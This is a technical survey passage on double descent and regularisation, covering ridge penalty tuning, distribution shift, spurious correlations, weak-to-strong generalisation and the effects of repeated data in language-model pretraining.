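The formula pσ²/r² requires the noise variance and the signal strength, and an analyst usually knows neither. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, estimate the penalty directly. They start from the error on new responses at the training inputs, for which the best penalty satisfies

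λ = σ² Σ w_i/Σ w_iβ_i², with w_i = t_i²/(t_i + λ)³

where β_i is the component of β along direction i. This is the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared components. If they all equal r²/p, it gives pσ²/r² again.

The weights depend on λ, so Timmermans and Alvarez insert a first guess on the right-hand side, compute a new λ and repeat. They prove that this converges when the noise is small enough. In practice they replace β and σ² with estimates, which takes one preliminary ridge regression when p is below n and the equivalent of two when p is above n. On synthetic data, the resulting penalties gave nearly the lowest possible error on new inputs too, across a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels. The right-hand side is always positive, so the method can't find a negative penalty, although Timmermans and Alvarez note that the best penalty may be negative when p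 exceeds n.

The usual alternative is to try several penalties and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out samples. Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating multiple descents*, prove a guarantee for this procedure that covers any collection of linear predictors and doesn't assume a correct model. With high probability, the test error of the chosen predictor exceeds the lowest in the collection by a factor of at most about

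1 + C√(log(nK)/m)

where K is the number of candidates, m is the number of held-out samples and C depends on how heavy the tails of the data are. A bound on the ratio is useful near the interpolation threshold, where some candidates may have enormous errors. An ordinary bound on the difference would have to allow for the error in measuring those too.

The guarantee compares predictors trained on the samples that remain, so holding out many samples can worsen predictions or give a misleading error estimate. Five-fold cross-validation, for example, trains on four fifths of the data. With 1,000 features and 1,250 samples, that is exactly 1,000 samples, so the estimated error of minimum-norm least squares would be huge, although the excess risk of the fit to all 1,250 is only 0.04. Patil and colleagues therefore hold out a share of the data that shrinks to zero as n grows. Leaving out one sample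 at a time is another common remedy.

Tuning ridge regression is less sensitive to this problem. For independent features, the best λ doesn't depend on n when the penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients, is added to the total training error. A value chosen on four fifths of the data is then also right for all of it. If the software uses the average error instead, the best λ is proportional to 1/n, so the chosen value needs to be scaled down for the full dataset. All of this assumes that the held-out samples come from the same source as the data the model will be used on.

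### Making any predictor monotone

Patil and colleagues also use held-out data to choose how many samples to train on. Their "zero-step" procedure sets aside a small validation set and trains the predictor on random subsets of the remaining data, from almost none of it to all of it. For each subset size, it can average the predictions from several subsets. It then keeps the size with the lowest validation error, so it discards samples when doing so lowers that error.

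In the proportional limit, the procedure's test error is at most the lowest that the original predictor reaches at the current sample size or any smaller one. This bound cannot rise as the sample grows. The result holds for almost any predictor whose test error settles to a well-behaved limit, but the loss must also be convex if the procedure averages predictions. With one subset per size and a somewhat stronger assumption, the test error converges to the bound. Otherwise, Patil and colleagues prove only that the test error does not exceed the bound, so it could still rise slightly as samples are added.

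In the 1,000-feature problem, the bound on the excess risk follows the original curve down to 0.19 at 900 samples, stays level until the original curve returns to that value at about 1,053 samples, and then follows it again. Tuned ridge reaches 0.095 at 1,000 samples. The procedure with a single subset prevents the extra samples from doing harm but doesn't use them to improve predictions.

Patil and colleagues simulated independent Gaussian features with 1,000 samples, 100 of them held out, and between 100 and 10,000 features, averaging over 100 datasets for each setting. At signal-to-noise ratios of 4 and 1, the test error of the zero-step procedure never rose as p/n fell. With one subset per size, the error closely followed the monotone bound, apart from a small increase because 100 samples were held out. Averaging over more subsets of each size brought the error well below the bound, especially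 near the threshold. They had no theoretical explanation for this at the time. For minimum-norm least squares, it is explained by the later result that averaging over all subsets is equivalent to ridge regression.

The same pattern has been observed for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, so the procedure also works for a predictor that isn't a form of ridge regression. A "one-step" version fits the predictor to one subset, calculates its errors on a second subset, fits those errors with a minimum-norm model, and adds the result to the original predictor. The second subset has to be separate because a model that fits the first one exactly has no errors there. The limiting bound for this version is also monotone and can be strictly lower than the bound for the zero-step procedure.

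## Regression when training and test data differ

A model fitted to property sales in the city centre may predict the prices of suburban flats poorly, and neither a larger model nor more sales from the centre will necessarily help. Even when the training and test data come from the same source, a subtler mismatch can raise the error, because the minimum-norm rule counts all coefficients equally while test error gives more weight to mistakes along directions in which new data vary more.

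### Correct extra data that raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) isolates this second mismatch in a problem with three features and no noise. The true coefficients are (2, 0, 1), and the only training sample has features (0, 0, 1) and response 1, so the minimum-norm fit is (0, 0, 1). Adding a second sample, with features (1, 1, 0) and the correct response of 2, requires b₁ + b₂ = 2, and the minimum-norm fit becomes (1, 1, 1). The first coefficient has moved halfway to its true value, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 1.

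In the (b₁, b₂) plane, the true coefficients are at (2, 0) and the first fit is at the origin. The new sample confines the fit to the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the minimum-norm fit is the point on that line nearest the origin, (1, 1). This reduces the squared distance to the true coefficients from 4 to 2. But if the features are uncorrelated with variances s₁ and s₂, the excess risk changes from 4s₁ to s₁ + s₂, so the new sample increases the excess risk whenever s₂ is more than three times s₁. With variances of 1 and 10, it rises from 4 to 11.

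For general coefficients β₁ and β₂, the excess risk before the new sample is s₁β₁² + s₂β₂². Afterwards both fitted coefficients equal (β₁ + β₂)/2, so the excess risk is (s₁ + s₂)(β₁ − β₂)²/4. If β₁ + β₂ is positive, the second expression is larger exactly when

s₂(β₁ − 3β₂) > s₁(3β₁ − β₂)

When β₁ > β₂ > 0, harm therefore requires that β₂ < β₁/3 and that the second feature vary sufficiently more than the first.

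Raghunathan and colleagues extend this to any number of features and extra samples. Let v be the part of the missing coefficients that the extra data recover, and w the part still missing afterwards. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the features, the excess risk falls by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

Only the second term can be negative. In the example, v is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1) in the first two features. Before the extra sample, v and w cancelled in the second feature, and recovering only v removes the cancellation. The formula gives 11 − 18 = −7, which matches the rise from 4 to 11. The second term is zero if all directions have the same variance, or if the samples together span the whole space, which makes w zero. It is also zero for a single extra sample that lies along an eigenvector of Σ and at right angles to the earlier samples.

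Even when the extra sample is a random Gaussian draw with the same variances of 1 and 10, the expected excess risk rises from 4 to about 6.3, then falls to zero with another draw. The same mechanism raised the bias in the earlier problem with 30 features, where most of the signal was in a weak direction.

The effect matters in practice because people often add altered copies of their training data. Adversarial training, for example, adds slightly changed inputs that fool the current model, labeled as the originals were. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the danger by fitting a smooth curve (a cubic spline) to a few points on a staircase. The original points lie near a straight line, and the fitted curve predicts well. Adding correct points close to the originals forces the curve to follow the flat steps, and it then swings far from the staircase where data are sparse. Here the large-scale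 shape of the curve corresponds to high-variance directions and the local steps to low-variance ones.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, adversarial training raised a network's accuracy on adversarially altered images from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The drop in ordinary accuracy shrank as the training set grew, which is more consistent with a shortage of data than with accuracy and robustness always being in conflict. By contrast, training on rotated and shifted copies of images slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

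The remedy, robust self-training, also uses unlabelled inputs. Among the fits that satisfy the constraints from the extra data, it chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the original fit's. In the three-feature example with variances 1 and 10, this gives the fit (1.82, 0.18, 1) and an excess risk of 0.36. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression the method never does worse than the original fit. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, its accuracy was 91.8% on ordinary images and 58.5% on altered ones. Some of the gain in ordinary accuracy may come from the additional images, because a network that used them without adversarial training reached 96.4%.

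### Larger models and rare groups

An average over all test data can also hide a rise in error on part of them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied data in which an irrelevant attribute usually accompanies the right answer. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. The paper measured error on the worst of the four combinations of label and attribute.

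They trained every model with weights that made the four groups count equally. On CelebA, they widened a convolutional network from 1 to 96 times a base width. On Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random ReLU features of each image. In both cases, average test error fell as the models grew, while worst-group error rose.

| Data | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models with zero training error |
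|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated | 28.5% | about 55% |

The simulated data had 3,000 samples, 90% of them in the majority groups, and a spurious feature that was much less noisy than the true one. Large models had the lowest worst-group error when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious feature carried no information. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, so increasing model size mostly removed the benefit that reweighting gives small models.

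Memorising examples takes large coefficients, so a minimum-norm model avoids it. Suppose 1,000 training points have labels of 1 or −1. The spurious feature equals the label for 950 of them and has the opposite sign for the other 50. The core feature equals the label plus noise of unit variance. Each point also has a very large number of pure-noise features, which form a vector of length 1 that is almost at right angles to every other point's noise vector. The model has to predict at least 1 for every positive label and at most −1 for every negative one. As in benign overfitting, it can correct its prediction for a single point by δ if it adds δ times that point's noise vector to its coefficients, which adds δ² to their squared norm.

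A model that gives the spurious feature a coefficient of 1 fits the 950 points and has to correct the other 50 by 2 each, so its squared norm is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201. A model that uses the core feature instead has to correct the points in every group whose core feature is too noisy, so its squared norm is at least about 460 whatever coefficient it uses. The minimum-norm rule therefore selects the spurious feature, even though that model gets almost every new minority point wrong and the core model gets only 16% of the points in each group wrong. If the groups were equal in size, a model that relied on the spurious feature would have a squared norm of at least 1,000, and the rule would select the core feature.

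Sagawa and colleagues prove the result for fits that combine both features. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a reweighted model without noise features can have a worst-group error below a quarter. Their proof requires at least 2,000 majority points for every minority point, a far greater imbalance than in the experiments.

Reweighting fails in large models because a model that fits every training point exactly does so whatever the points' weights. Discarding majority points changes which points the model must fit. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. On balanced subsets, larger models also had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones. Discarding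 data also helped in the 1,000-feature problem, but because of an interpolation peak rather than imbalance.

### When only the inputs change

More parameters can also make a model less sensitive to a change in the data. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the test error of random-features regression under covariate shift, where the inputs have different covariance matrices in training and testing but the relation between inputs and responses stays the same. Once the model has more features than samples, adding features never raises the error on the shifted data. Without a penalty, the error on shifted data is also an exact linear function of the error on unshifted data as the number of excess features varies, so the two errors fall together.

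This is consistent with the results on rare groups, because in those experiments the relation itself changes. The core feature is noisy, so the background is useful evidence about the bird in the training data, but it is misleading in the minority groups. A model that learns the training relation more accurately can therefore do worse on those groups. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the true coefficients have no preferred direction, so a shift can't single out the part of the signal that the model has learned badly.

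Under covariate shift, tuning the ridge penalty may not remove the peak at the threshold. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that a peak remained when they chose the penalty using unshifted data, but that the error never rose with model size when they chose it to minimise the error on shifted data. With a nonlinear activation, changing the overall scale of the inputs could also make the bias rise and fall as features were added or as the penalty increased.

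### How a penalty creates reliance on a spurious feature

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) examine ordinary regression without reweighting or groups. The response depends only on core features, but these are correlated with other, spurious features. To measure how much the model relies on the spurious features, they replace each sample's core features with those of an unrelated sample and calculate the covariance between the model's prediction and the original response. Any covariance must come from the spurious features.

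Below the interpolation threshold, least squares without a penalty does not rely on spurious features on average, because its expected coefficients are the true ones. Ridge regression can rely on them even with unlimited data. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, both with unit variance and with a correlation of 0.8, and the true coefficients are (1, 0). With a penalty of 0.1 on the average error, ridge regression then gives (0.81, 0.14). The penalty shrinks the core coefficient, and a small coefficient on the spurious feature makes up for part of that shrinkage while adding little to the penalty. The excess risk is 0.014 if the features have the same correlation in the test data and 0.057 if they are independent there.

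Tuning doesn't solve this problem if the tuning data share the correlation. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that minimises ordinary test error lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious features. They also show that the self-induced penalty of a random-features model with many parameters has the same effect. The memorisation account is therefore incomplete, because a large model can rely on a spurious feature through shrinkage alone, with no minority points to memorise.

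A penalty seems to have the opposite effect in the experiments on rare groups, where stronger regularisation reduced the worst-group error of large models. But those models were trained with a weighted loss, and a penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit lets the weights take effect again. Whether a penalty helps when a correlation in the training data fails at test time therefore depends on the training objective as well as on model size.

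### Tuned ridge regression under any shift

If the penalty is optimal for the test distribution, more samples do not raise the test error of ridge regression, even when the training data come from a different distribution. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves this in the proportional limit. This extends the earlier result for matching training and test distributions, and the proof again uses the equivalence between ridge regression and averaging models fitted to subsets of the data. The covariance of the inputs and the relation between inputs and responses may both differ between training and test data in any way, within mild limits on extreme values and variances.

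The theorem compares the best achievable errors at different sample sizes, so the penalty must minimise the error on the shifted data. Patil and colleagues do not offer a general way to find this penalty from data, but ordinary cross-validation can find it if the true coefficients are random and equally large on average in all directions. The best penalty is then still pσ²/r², whatever the covariance of the test inputs. They also show that no fixed positive penalty guarantees a monotone curve at every noise level, even without a shift.

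Otherwise a shift can change even the sign of the best penalty. In the 1,000-feature problem (r² = 1 and σ² = 0.01) with 500 samples, the best penalty without a shift is 10. Suppose the test inputs have four times the variance along β and are otherwise unchanged. The error from missing part of the signal becomes four times as large, while the error from fitting noise hardly changes. The excess risk on the shifted data is 1.29 with the old penalty of 10 and 1.26 with no penalty. The best penalty is about −67, which undoes part of the minimum-norm rule's shrinkage and lowers the excess risk to 1.08.

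With fewer features than samples, a covariate shift cannot make the best penalty negative, but a change in the coefficients can. For example, if all the true coefficients double between training and testing, a negative penalty helps by enlarging the fitted coefficients.

Patil and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They turned each image into 1,000 random Fourier features, used ridge regression on 64 training images to predict the digit's value, and averaged the error over 100 training sets. They created a shift by removing more and more digits from the test set.

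| Digits removed from the test set | Best penalty (on the average training error) |
|---|---|
| none | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

The best penalty falls steadily at first, then becomes positive again when the digit 1 is also removed. They suggest that removing the 1s makes the signal less aligned with the directions in which the test images vary. The lowest achievable error rises with each removal, so tuning the penalty does not fully offset the shift.

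In a second experiment, they varied the number of training images from 25 to 200. With the best penalty, the error fell steadily on all five test sets, as the theorem predicts. But with 1,000 features, all these sample sizes are far below the interpolation threshold, so the experiment does not test whether tuning removes a peak at the threshold.

### A student that inherits its teacher's peak

The training responses can also come from another model. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and in some settings GPT-4 then outperformed GPT-2. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a version of it in linear regression. A teacher fits ridge regression to noisy responses and then labels fresh inputs. A student fits ridge regression to those labels without using any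 true responses.

The teacher's labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, so they contain no noise that could cause a separate interpolation peak in the student. Without a penalty, a student with at least as many inputs as features copies the teacher's coefficients, including their errors. With unlimited inputs and a penalty λ added to the average error, the student divides all the teacher's coefficients by 1 + λ. The table applies this to the same 1,000-feature problem.

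| Teacher's samples | Teacher without penalty | Student, penalty 0.1 | Student, best penalty | Teacher with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | infinite | infinite | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.059 |

With a fixed penalty, the student's test error has the same peak as its teacher's, at the teacher's threshold rather than its own. Choosing the best student penalty for each teacher caps the peak at the null risk but doesn't remove it. A penalty on the teacher mainly shrinks its coefficients along the few directions that its training data covers poorly, where most of its errors are. The student's inputs cover all directions equally well, so its penalty shrinks the signal as much as the errors.

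Moniri and Hassani found the same pattern for students with ten inputs per feature. When the teacher had no penalty, the student's error peaked where the teacher had as many samples as features, for several values of the student's penalty. The peak disappeared when the teacher used its best penalty. When the teacher used 15% of that penalty, the student's error still rose and fell.

They also prove when the student can beat the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, no positive penalty on the student helps, because the teacher has already shrunk its coefficients enough. If the teacher's penalty is too small and the student has more inputs than features, some range of small penalties always makes the student better than the teacher. A student with fewer inputs than features loses part of what the teacher learned, and can beat the teacher only under a further condition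 on the noise and the sample sizes, with a penalty that is neither too small nor too large.

A student can have lower error than even a well-tuned teacher if it uses information that the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani show this for a student that penalises coefficients less along a direction close to the true β, as a model might after earlier training on related tasks. The student's error falls as that direction gets closer to β.

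## Neural networks and language models

A neural network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, so its output is not a linear function of its weights and the regression formulas do not apply to it directly. Hastie and colleagues give a two-step argument that the formulas may still describe some networks.

### From a network to a linear model

The first step is linearisation. Let f(z; θ) be the output of a network with input z and weights θ, and let θ₀ be the random weights it starts from. If the network has so many weights that training barely moves any of them, then

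f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + x(z)·β

where β is the change in the weights and x(z) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at θ₀. If the initial output is close to zero, this is a linear regression with one feature per weight. The features are complicated functions of the input, but training leaves them alone. Gradient descent starts at β = 0, so it ends at the exact fit that changes the weights least, which is minimum-norm least squares.

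The second step replaces the features x(z), whose distribution is usually too complicated to analyse, with Gaussian features that have the same means and covariances. The universality hypothesis is that this doesn't change the test error of ridge and minimum-norm regression. If so, the general formula for correlated features applies. Hastie and colleagues prove one case, showing that random features whose activation has no linear part, such as |t| minus a constant, give the same limiting risk as independent Gaussian features, whatever the number of original inputs. Later work confirmed universality in other examples, but Hastie and colleagues do not expect it to hold for every network and every data distribution.

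A network with two weights, u and v, shows how linearisation can fail. Its output is uvz, and it learns in small gradient steps from a single sample with z = 1 and response 1. If the network starts at u = 10 and v = 0, it ends at about u = 10.0005 and v = 0.1. The linear model's feature for v is the derivative uz, which has changed by 0.005%, so the linear model is almost exact. If the network starts at u = 0.1 and v = 0, both weights end close to 1. The same feature has grown about tenfold, and the linear model wrongly predicts v = 10.

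Researchers call the first case lazy training and the second feature learning. Hastie and colleagues restrict their argument to lazy training and warn that learned features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges but not how it learns features. Since practical networks learn features, regression theory suggests which effects to look for in them, but experiments are needed to determine the size of the error.

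### The 2019 experiments

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained ResNet18s (18-layer image classifiers), five-layer convolutional networks and six-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They varied the width of each type and trained for a long time, up to 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets. In some runs they gave up to 20% of the training images a random wrong label, fixed throughout training.

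| Task and network | Wrong labels | Peak as width grows | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

The peak in test error occurs where the network becomes just able to fit its training data, and it grows with the share of wrong labels. The paper gives the heights of the peaks only in plots. Wrong labels, more samples and altered copies of the images all make the data harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks.

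Nakkiran and colleagues don't think label noise is the real cause. If a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn produced the wrong labels, the labels would contain no randomness, but they would affect training as random ones do and the test error curve would not change. Similarly, in the linear model with omitted features, the signal from those features acted as noise and produced a peak by itself.

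In the translation experiment, more data made some models worse. Transformers learned to translate from German to English using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences from TED talks. The larger set gave a lower test loss at most model sizes. But fitting it took a larger model, so the test loss peaked at a larger size, and over a range of sizes the models trained on 18,000 sentences did worse than those trained on 4,000. The effect was milder for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where, for a range of widths, four times as many images brought no improvement.

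Test error peaked during training only when the training data included wrong labels. In a large ResNet18, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the last training images, and fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, it fell and then rose, and in small networks it only fell.

Stopping each run at its best moment removed most of these effects. With the best stopping time, 18,000 sentences were always better than 4,000. One exception was the ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without wrong labels, where test error still peaked as width increased. The paper also includes convolutional networks that had a peak despite a small fixed weight decay of 0.0005. As in ridge regression, a penalty that is too small leaves part of the peak. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Deep double descent*, is therefore slightly too simple when it says the peak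 appears without early stopping or regularisation.

### Effective model complexity

A neural network's threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the number of parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples n on which its average training error is at most some small ε. The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the training time, so longer training raises the complexity. For minimum-norm regression on random features, the effective model complexity is the number of features.

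According to the hypothesis, any change that raises the effective complexity lowers test error if that complexity is well below or well above n. If it is close to n, such a change may lower or raise test error.

One objection to this quantity is that it can't be used to predict where the peak will be before training starts. Measuring it requires running the training procedure on datasets of several sizes, and the result changes with the labels and the training time. However, the definition isn't circular, because it uses only training error, while the peak is in test error. Older measures such as the VC dimension depend on neither the labels nor the training procedure, so they can't explain why wrong labels move the peak or why it appears during training.

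A more serious problem is that the hypothesis is vague. Nakkiran and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb, and they acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "well below" and "well above" the threshold. Almost any rise in test error can therefore be counted as close to the threshold, and a curve with no rise can also be made to fit the hypothesis. The hypothesis is useful mainly as a warning that test error may rise when a network only just fits its training data. A developer can tell from the training error alone whether a network is in this position, but not whether the test error has a peak or how high it is.

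### One pass through a large corpus

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For models that see each token once, the standard description is the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining constants come from fitting the law to many runs. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Under the law, the loss for a given amount of computation is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter.

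*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, and suggests that standard training practice may be the reason. The effect does occur elsewhere. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

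Single-pass training explains well why the scaling curves of language models show no peak in test error. Each batch of text is new to the model when the model predicts it, so the training loss estimates the loss on new text. Because passages are not repeated, memorising them brings no benefit, and the model stays far from an exact fit of its training data. Developers also usually increase the data along with the model, keeping the ratio of parameters to tokens roughly constant, so their scaling curves do not cross an interpolation threshold. In linear regression with independent features, fitting with 20 samples per parameter would add only about 5% of the noise variance to the test error. The comparison is loose, since tokens are not independent samples and the features of a language model are not fixed.

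This protection depends on a supply of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers who run out of new text have to train on the same text several times, and the model can then lower its training loss by memorising that text.

### Repeated data and weight decay

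Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data raised the test loss. Even with the best number of passes and learning rate for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

This result alone is weak evidence that increasing model size worsens predictions. The two losses were within about 0.02 of each other, and the larger model had 16 layers instead of 24, which Kim and colleagues mention as another possible cause. But when they trained every model for four passes over the data, the training loss fell with size while the test loss rose, as one would expect from overfitting. They did not test whether the test loss falls again in still larger models, so they did not demonstrate double descent.

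The result changed when they also tuned weight decay separately for each size.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size and followed the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Without the stronger weight decay, the best loss was about 3.75. Reusing the small model's weight decay of 0.8 at every size made the curve non-monotone again.

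Kim and colleagues point out that this agrees with the theory of tuned ridge regression. That theory does not apply here, however, because it covers squared error and models that are linear in their parameters. The limiting loss of 3.43 is less certain than the steady fall, because the curve has three constants fitted to only four data points.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 with strong weight decay and retuned settings. Also training on copies of the text with random tokens hidden lowered the loss further, which they estimate helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

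The remedy may not work for models that have already been trained. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaging several models helped but stronger weight decay did not.

### The cost of a repeated token

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm from repetition in hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. An earlier law for repeated data treats each further pass as worth less than the one before, but never as harmful, so it can't describe a rising loss. They instead add a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form it is

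P × (extra passes) × N/U

where U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

Each law was tested by training the model it recommends for 500 million unique tokens. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for two amounts of computation.

| Law | Recommended model, 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Recommended model, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity |
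|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Earlier law for repeated data | 550 million, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Law with a penalty | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 17.73 |

A developer who followed either of the first two laws would have doubled the computation and got a worse model. Although the best model in the table is also the largest, combining a large model with many passes over the data makes the results worse.

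Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found almost the same penalty in separate experiments that compared each run on repeated data with one on the same number of new tokens. The excess loss was about 0.020 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text, where z is the number of extra passes times N/U, the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. When N equals U, a second pass adds about 0.02 bits per byte and ten extra passes add 0.24. N/U resembles the parameter ratio γ of linear regression, but it affects this excess loss only when data are repeated, because z is zero for a single pass whatever the size of the model.

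Tokens in a second pass were still 0.87 to 1.02 times as useful as new ones. But in about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same data, the model ended with a higher loss than after the single pass. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. They used one training recipe throughout, so stronger regularisation might raise these limits.

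### A peak in the number of copies

The language-model result that looks most like double descent appears when the number of copies of each repeated training document varies, instead of the number of parameters. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and drew 90% of them from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from repeated documents, either a large pool repeated a few times or a small pool repeated many times.

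Test loss was highest at intermediate numbers of copies. A model with 34 million parameters did worst with about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens, and one with 344 million did worst with about 155 copies of 4.5 million tokens. The highest losses were 1.0% to 4.2% above those of runs without repetition. Because loss falls slowly with computation, even a small increase in loss is equivalent to a large reduction in computation. At its worst, the 344-million-parameter model was only as good as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues based this conversion on six runs and regard the exact percentage as less reliable than the shape of the curve.

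They also obtained a peak of this kind in linear regression with omitted features, so it is not specific to transformers. Suppose a model has 10,000 recorded features and 100,000 training rows, 10,000 of the rows are copies of samples from a small pool, and the only noise is signal from unrecorded features. A sample with w copies has weight w in the least-squares fit. Its leverage, or how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself, is wδ/(1 + wδ), where δ is chosen so that the leverages of all distinct samples add up to 10,000. If D is the sum of the squared leverages, fitting adds D/(10,000 − D) times the unrecorded signal to the test error.

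| Copies of each repeated sample | Distinct repeated samples | Added error, relative to the unseen signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.133 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.126 |

With ten copies, a repeated sample has a leverage of 0.54, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary one, and the fit reproduces much of the unseen signal in 1,000 samples as if it were a real pattern. With 1,000 copies, the fit reproduces the repeated samples almost exactly, but there are only ten of them, so the added error is close to 0.125, the value for discarding the repeated rows. The model has ten times as many rows as parameters in every case, so this peak does not come from crossing p = n.

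### Reading a smooth scaling curve

A smooth test-error curve from small models is good evidence of how a somewhat larger model will perform if the developer has enough new text of the same kind, trains on it only once and keeps adjusting the training settings as before. It is much weaker evidence for a model that will train on the same data several times.

The loss predicted by the Chinchilla law falls as the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D) grows, for any positive fitted constants. A close fit to small runs is therefore no evidence that loss won't rise in larger ones. The law also implies that extra data benefits models of every size equally, but Xu and colleagues found that when data is repeated, larger models benefit more.

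Adding a penalty to the law doesn't make extrapolation safe either. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applies the law fitted by Lovelace and colleagues to larger compute budgets. For 100 million unique tokens, the predicted loss of the best available model starts rising at around 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues had tested their recommendations only at budgets where the predicted loss was still falling, so they did not notice the rise.

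In Baron and colleagues' own experiments, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and the loss rose with further computation. Rules for scaling weight decay and learning rate with model size, data and passes lowered the minimum and delayed the rise, but the loss still rose at the largest amounts of computation. This is consistent with the steady fall that Kim and colleagues found, because they tuned each model individually, while Baron and colleagues had to extrapolate their rules to larger models or more passes than they had tested. The loss fell throughout only when they also used computation to train several models and average them, which brought it below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations. Averaging also removed much of the peak in random-features regression.

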